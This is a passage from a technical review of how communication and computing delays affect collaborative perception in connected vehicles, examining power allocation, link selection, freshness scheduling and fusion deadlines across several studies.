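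Some of the scores don't fit this explanation. With three vehicles, smaller messages lowered the method's AP@0.7 from 0.623 to 0.517. In another test, with five vehicles and full-size messages, lengthening the cycle from 0.1 to 0.2 s raised AP@0.7 from 0.138 to 0.404, although a longer cycle shouldn't make messages fresher. The simulation rounds delays to whole frames partly at random, which may contribute to these jumps. Whatever their cause, jumps this large make a difference of 0.06 in AP@0.7, like the loss with five vehicles, weak evidence by itself.

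### Problems with the radio model

The simulation limits power to 23 W, which is probably a mistake for 23 dBm (about 0.2 W), a usual limit for vehicle radios. The mistake may matter little, because interference is so much stronger than noise that only the ratios between the powers affect the results. Even at 0.2 W, the van's signal in the example would reach the blue car almost four million times stronger than the noise in the model.

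An error in the interference formula is more serious. The formula uses the distance from the white car to the van, so it calculates the interference at the sender, but the white car's signal disturbs the van's message at the receiver, the blue car. In the example, the formula would give equal delays when the white car transmits at about a third of the van's power, while the real delays would be 0.41 and 2.1 s, as in the second row of the table. The method would still shift power in the right direction but stop too early. The formula also ignores interference from messages meant for other receivers.

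The comparison also favors the method. At the data rates measured for the radios in CooperScene, 0.6 to 2.2 Mbit/s, a 1.06 MB message would take 4 to 14 s, which is much less than the mean of 44 s but much more than 0.26 s.

Vehicles can also avoid most of this interference by taking turns. At 27 Mbit/s, the rate assumed in V2X-ViT, the white car could deliver its message in 0.31 s and the van could deliver its own by 0.63 s. Both would arrive sooner than the 0.85 s that the best power setting achieves. Setting powers jointly also requires collecting every vehicle's position and sending out the results, and the model does not count the time this takes. Wu, Peng and Yu did not test the method on real radios.

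Despite these problems, it still holds that when vehicles share a channel at the same time, shifting power towards the weakest link shortens the longest delay and narrows the spread. Reducing message size makes this more useful, because it can bring the evened-out delay below the point where boxes fail. The gains are unlikely to be the same size on real roads. The experiment also can't show that evenness itself improves detection, because the method also shortened the average delay at least 40-fold.

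### Choosing partners with fast links

A vehicle can also avoid long delays by not using its slowest links. Hu and colleagues outline a scheme of this kind in their 2024 article, and Hu, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Communications in Collaborative Perception with Domain Alignment for Autonomous Driving*, give the formulas. The delay from vehicle i to vehicle j is

D_ij = γ_ij · A_ij / r_ij

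where A_ij is the amount of data, γ_ij the share that remains after compression and r_ij the transmission rate, which can't exceed the Shannon capacity. The scheme chooses the links and the compression that minimise the average delay over the links in use. It can use at most as many links as there are sub-channels. Nearby vehicles must keep more of their data, because γ_ij has to be at least β · e^(−L), where L is the distance and β a constant.

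Taken literally, this objective would leave only one link. If three links have delays of 50, 150 and 400 ms, the average is 200 ms. Dropping the slowest reduces it to 100 ms, and dropping the next reduces it to 50 ms. The formulas set a maximum number of links but no minimum, and they don't account for which vehicle can see the hidden pedestrian. A practical version would need a minimum number of partners or a reward for what each one adds.

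Hu and colleagues tested the whole system on camera images from OPV2V. The system labelled each patch of a bird's-eye-view map as road, lane or vehicle, and was scored on the IoU between the predicted and true areas. It scored 55.06 overall, compared with 52.95 for CoBEVT, the next best. Without a step that makes the colours and brightness of different cars' images more alike, it scored 54.08, so that step accounted for almost half of the lead.

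A separate test of the delay-minimising step is more informative. The step raised the IoU by 0.80 points for roads, 1.00 for lanes and 1.94 for vehicles. Vehicles should benefit most from fresher messages because they move, although roads and lanes also gained. The simulated radio had 200 MHz of bandwidth, ten times as much as the channel in CooperScene, so the gain could be quite different on a real link.

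*PACP* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, takes the content of the messages into account. It ranks nearby vehicles by how their bird's-eye view correlates with the ego vehicle's, then chooses the links, transmission rates and compression together.

### Scheduling by freshness

When a channel can't carry every update at once, a scheduler has to choose which to send next. Minimising Age of Information favours the updates that have waited longest, but some old information is harmless. For example, a vehicle that can see a junction itself doesn't need a broadcast about it.

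Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Update the Unseen Only*, build this into the definition of age. In their system, a base station with its own sensors divides the road into areas and can broadcast updates for only a few of them in each 0.1 s time slot. The age of a vehicle's information about an area is zero while the vehicle can see the area, and one slot after a broadcast. Otherwise it grows by one every slot. The scheduler, LocMW, gives each area the score

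ρ · A / (1 − ρ + ρ · η)

and broadcasts those with the highest scores. A is the estimated total age across all vehicles that need the area but can't see it. ρ is the probability that such a vehicle will still be in that position one slot later, and η is how often a good random schedule would broadcast the area.

Suppose two areas both have a total age of 15 slots and an η of 0.1. One is behind a parked lorry and stays hidden from the vehicles for a long time, so its ρ is 0.95 and its score is 98. The other is about to come into view, so its ρ is 0.5 and its score is 14. The base station therefore broadcasts the area behind the lorry and lets the vehicles see the other themselves.

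Ma and colleagues simulated the scheduler with vehicle tracks that drones recorded in Athens. Compared with a scheduler that considers neither age nor what vehicles can see for themselves, it reduced the total age by up to 31.6% in these simulations and raised average precision at an IoU of 0.7 by up to 16.3% on V2X-Sim. The paper's introduction gives different maximum gains, 37.5% for age and 6.79% for precision, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

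*Timeliness-Oriented Scheduling and Resource Allocation in Multi-Region Collaborative Perception* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) schedules whole regions. Each region has several roadside sensors, which send features to a base station for fusion. Fusion has to wait for the slowest sensor, so the method divides the region's bandwidth so that all the sensors finish together. If two sensors have 6 and 2 Mbit to send and share 20 Mbit/s equally, they take 0.6 and 0.2 s, and fusion has to wait 0.6 s. If they get 15 and 5 Mbit/s instead, both finish after 0.4 s.

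Their scheduler, TAMP, also chooses how much data each region sends. A larger message contains more detail but arrives later, so TAMP needs an estimate of how accuracy depends on both size and age. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Where2comm on RCooper, a dataset of real roadside recordings. As messages aged, accuracy fell quickly at first and then levelled off. It fell faster on open stretches of road than at intersections, probably because traffic moves faster on open road. TAMP gives priority to regions where an update would help most and holds back those that have exceeded their data budget.

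In simulations with 20 regions, where the base station could process five at a time, TAMP improved AP by up to 27% over the best competing scheduler. The competing schedulers used a fixed message size of 8 or 14 Mbit, so part of the gain must come from choosing the message size. Zhu and colleagues estimated the AP scores from their fitted curves instead of running a detector on the scheduled messages.

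These schedulers address the time that information spends waiting to be sent, but they do little to test uneven delay at the receiver. LocMW assumes that every broadcast reaches all vehicles within one slot, and TAMP's accuracy curves assign the same age to all the data in a region.

### Computing time

A faster radio link doesn't shorten the time that vehicles and roadside units spend computing. In the Waterloo system, each unit took an average of 52.1 ms to turn its sensor data into boxes, while sending small messages over a commercial 5G network took about 28 to 32 ms. Computing took longer than transmission but varied less, with a standard deviation of 4.1 ms compared with 8 to 13 ms. It therefore added more to the age of messages than to the differences in age between them.

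The ego vehicle's computing workload can grow with the number of collaborators. Many fusion networks use attention to compare every vehicle's features with every other's, so going from two vehicles to four quadruples the work in that step. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues timed four fusion networks on three graphics cards and found that the networks mostly needed less than 100 ms per frame. They also showed that an attacker can increase this time.

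Slow computing at the ego vehicle is especially harmful because it also delays the vehicle's own data. This is why, in Wu, Peng and Yu's OPV2V tests, delaying every vehicle's data lowered accuracy far more than delaying only the collaborators' messages.

### Wait for the slowest message or fuse what has arrived?

Waiting for messages makes the result older, just as slow computing does. Suppose three collaborators and the blue car capture the scene at the same moment, and the messages take 50, 150 and 400 ms to arrive. If the blue car waits for all three, it can fuse four maps from the same moment, and a moving car appears in only one place. But the result is 400 ms old, so a car travelling at 10 m/s has moved 4 m by then. If the blue car fuses after 150 ms, the moving car has travelled only 1.5 m, but the result is missing anything that only the slowest sender can see.

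In the Waterloo system, a cloud server makes this decision for the roadside units. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of each unit's delay and waits no longer than

deadline = the largest value of μ + n · σ among the units

With a higher n, more messages arrive in time, but the result can come later. When a message misses the deadline, the server moves the message's objects forward at their estimated speeds and adds them afterwards with reduced confidence.

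Ning and colleagues tested this rule with recorded 5G delays for eight units:

| Rule | Mean wait | Wait exceeded 1% of the time | All messages in time | Mean position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all | 44.1 ms | 75.7 ms | 100% | 0.193 m |
| Deadline with n = 2 | 42.4 ms | 57.0 ms | 97.9% | 0.187 m |
| Deadline with n = 3 | 42.5 ms | 63.2 ms | 98.9% | 0.187 m |

The deadline hardly changed the average wait, but with n = 2 it cut the longest waits by about a quarter. When a unit's message was missing, the server estimated the positions of that unit's objects from their last known positions, and no objects were lost. Raising n from 2 to 3 increased the share of complete results by one percentage point but didn't reduce the position error.

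The test is easy. The units' boxes were made by adding a random error of about 0.2 m to the true positions, so there were no false detections, and this artificial error accounts for most of the position error in the table. The waiting times also appear to leave out the 52.1 ms of computing. Either choice works when delays are this short and similar.

The decision matters much more for larger messages. Waiting for feature maps from all three collaborators in CooperScene would take 0.89 s over C-V2X for the smallest network and 107 s for the largest. In the Waterloo system, messages of 1 to 2 kB took 24 ms on average, and trimmed point clouds of 30 to 40 kB took 44 ms. Pairs of compressed images, at 500 to 600 kB, took 2.2 s, and 64% of them never arrived. If losses are independent, images from all eight units would arrive in fewer than 1 in 3,000 attempts, so a server that waited for a complete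 set would almost never produce a result.
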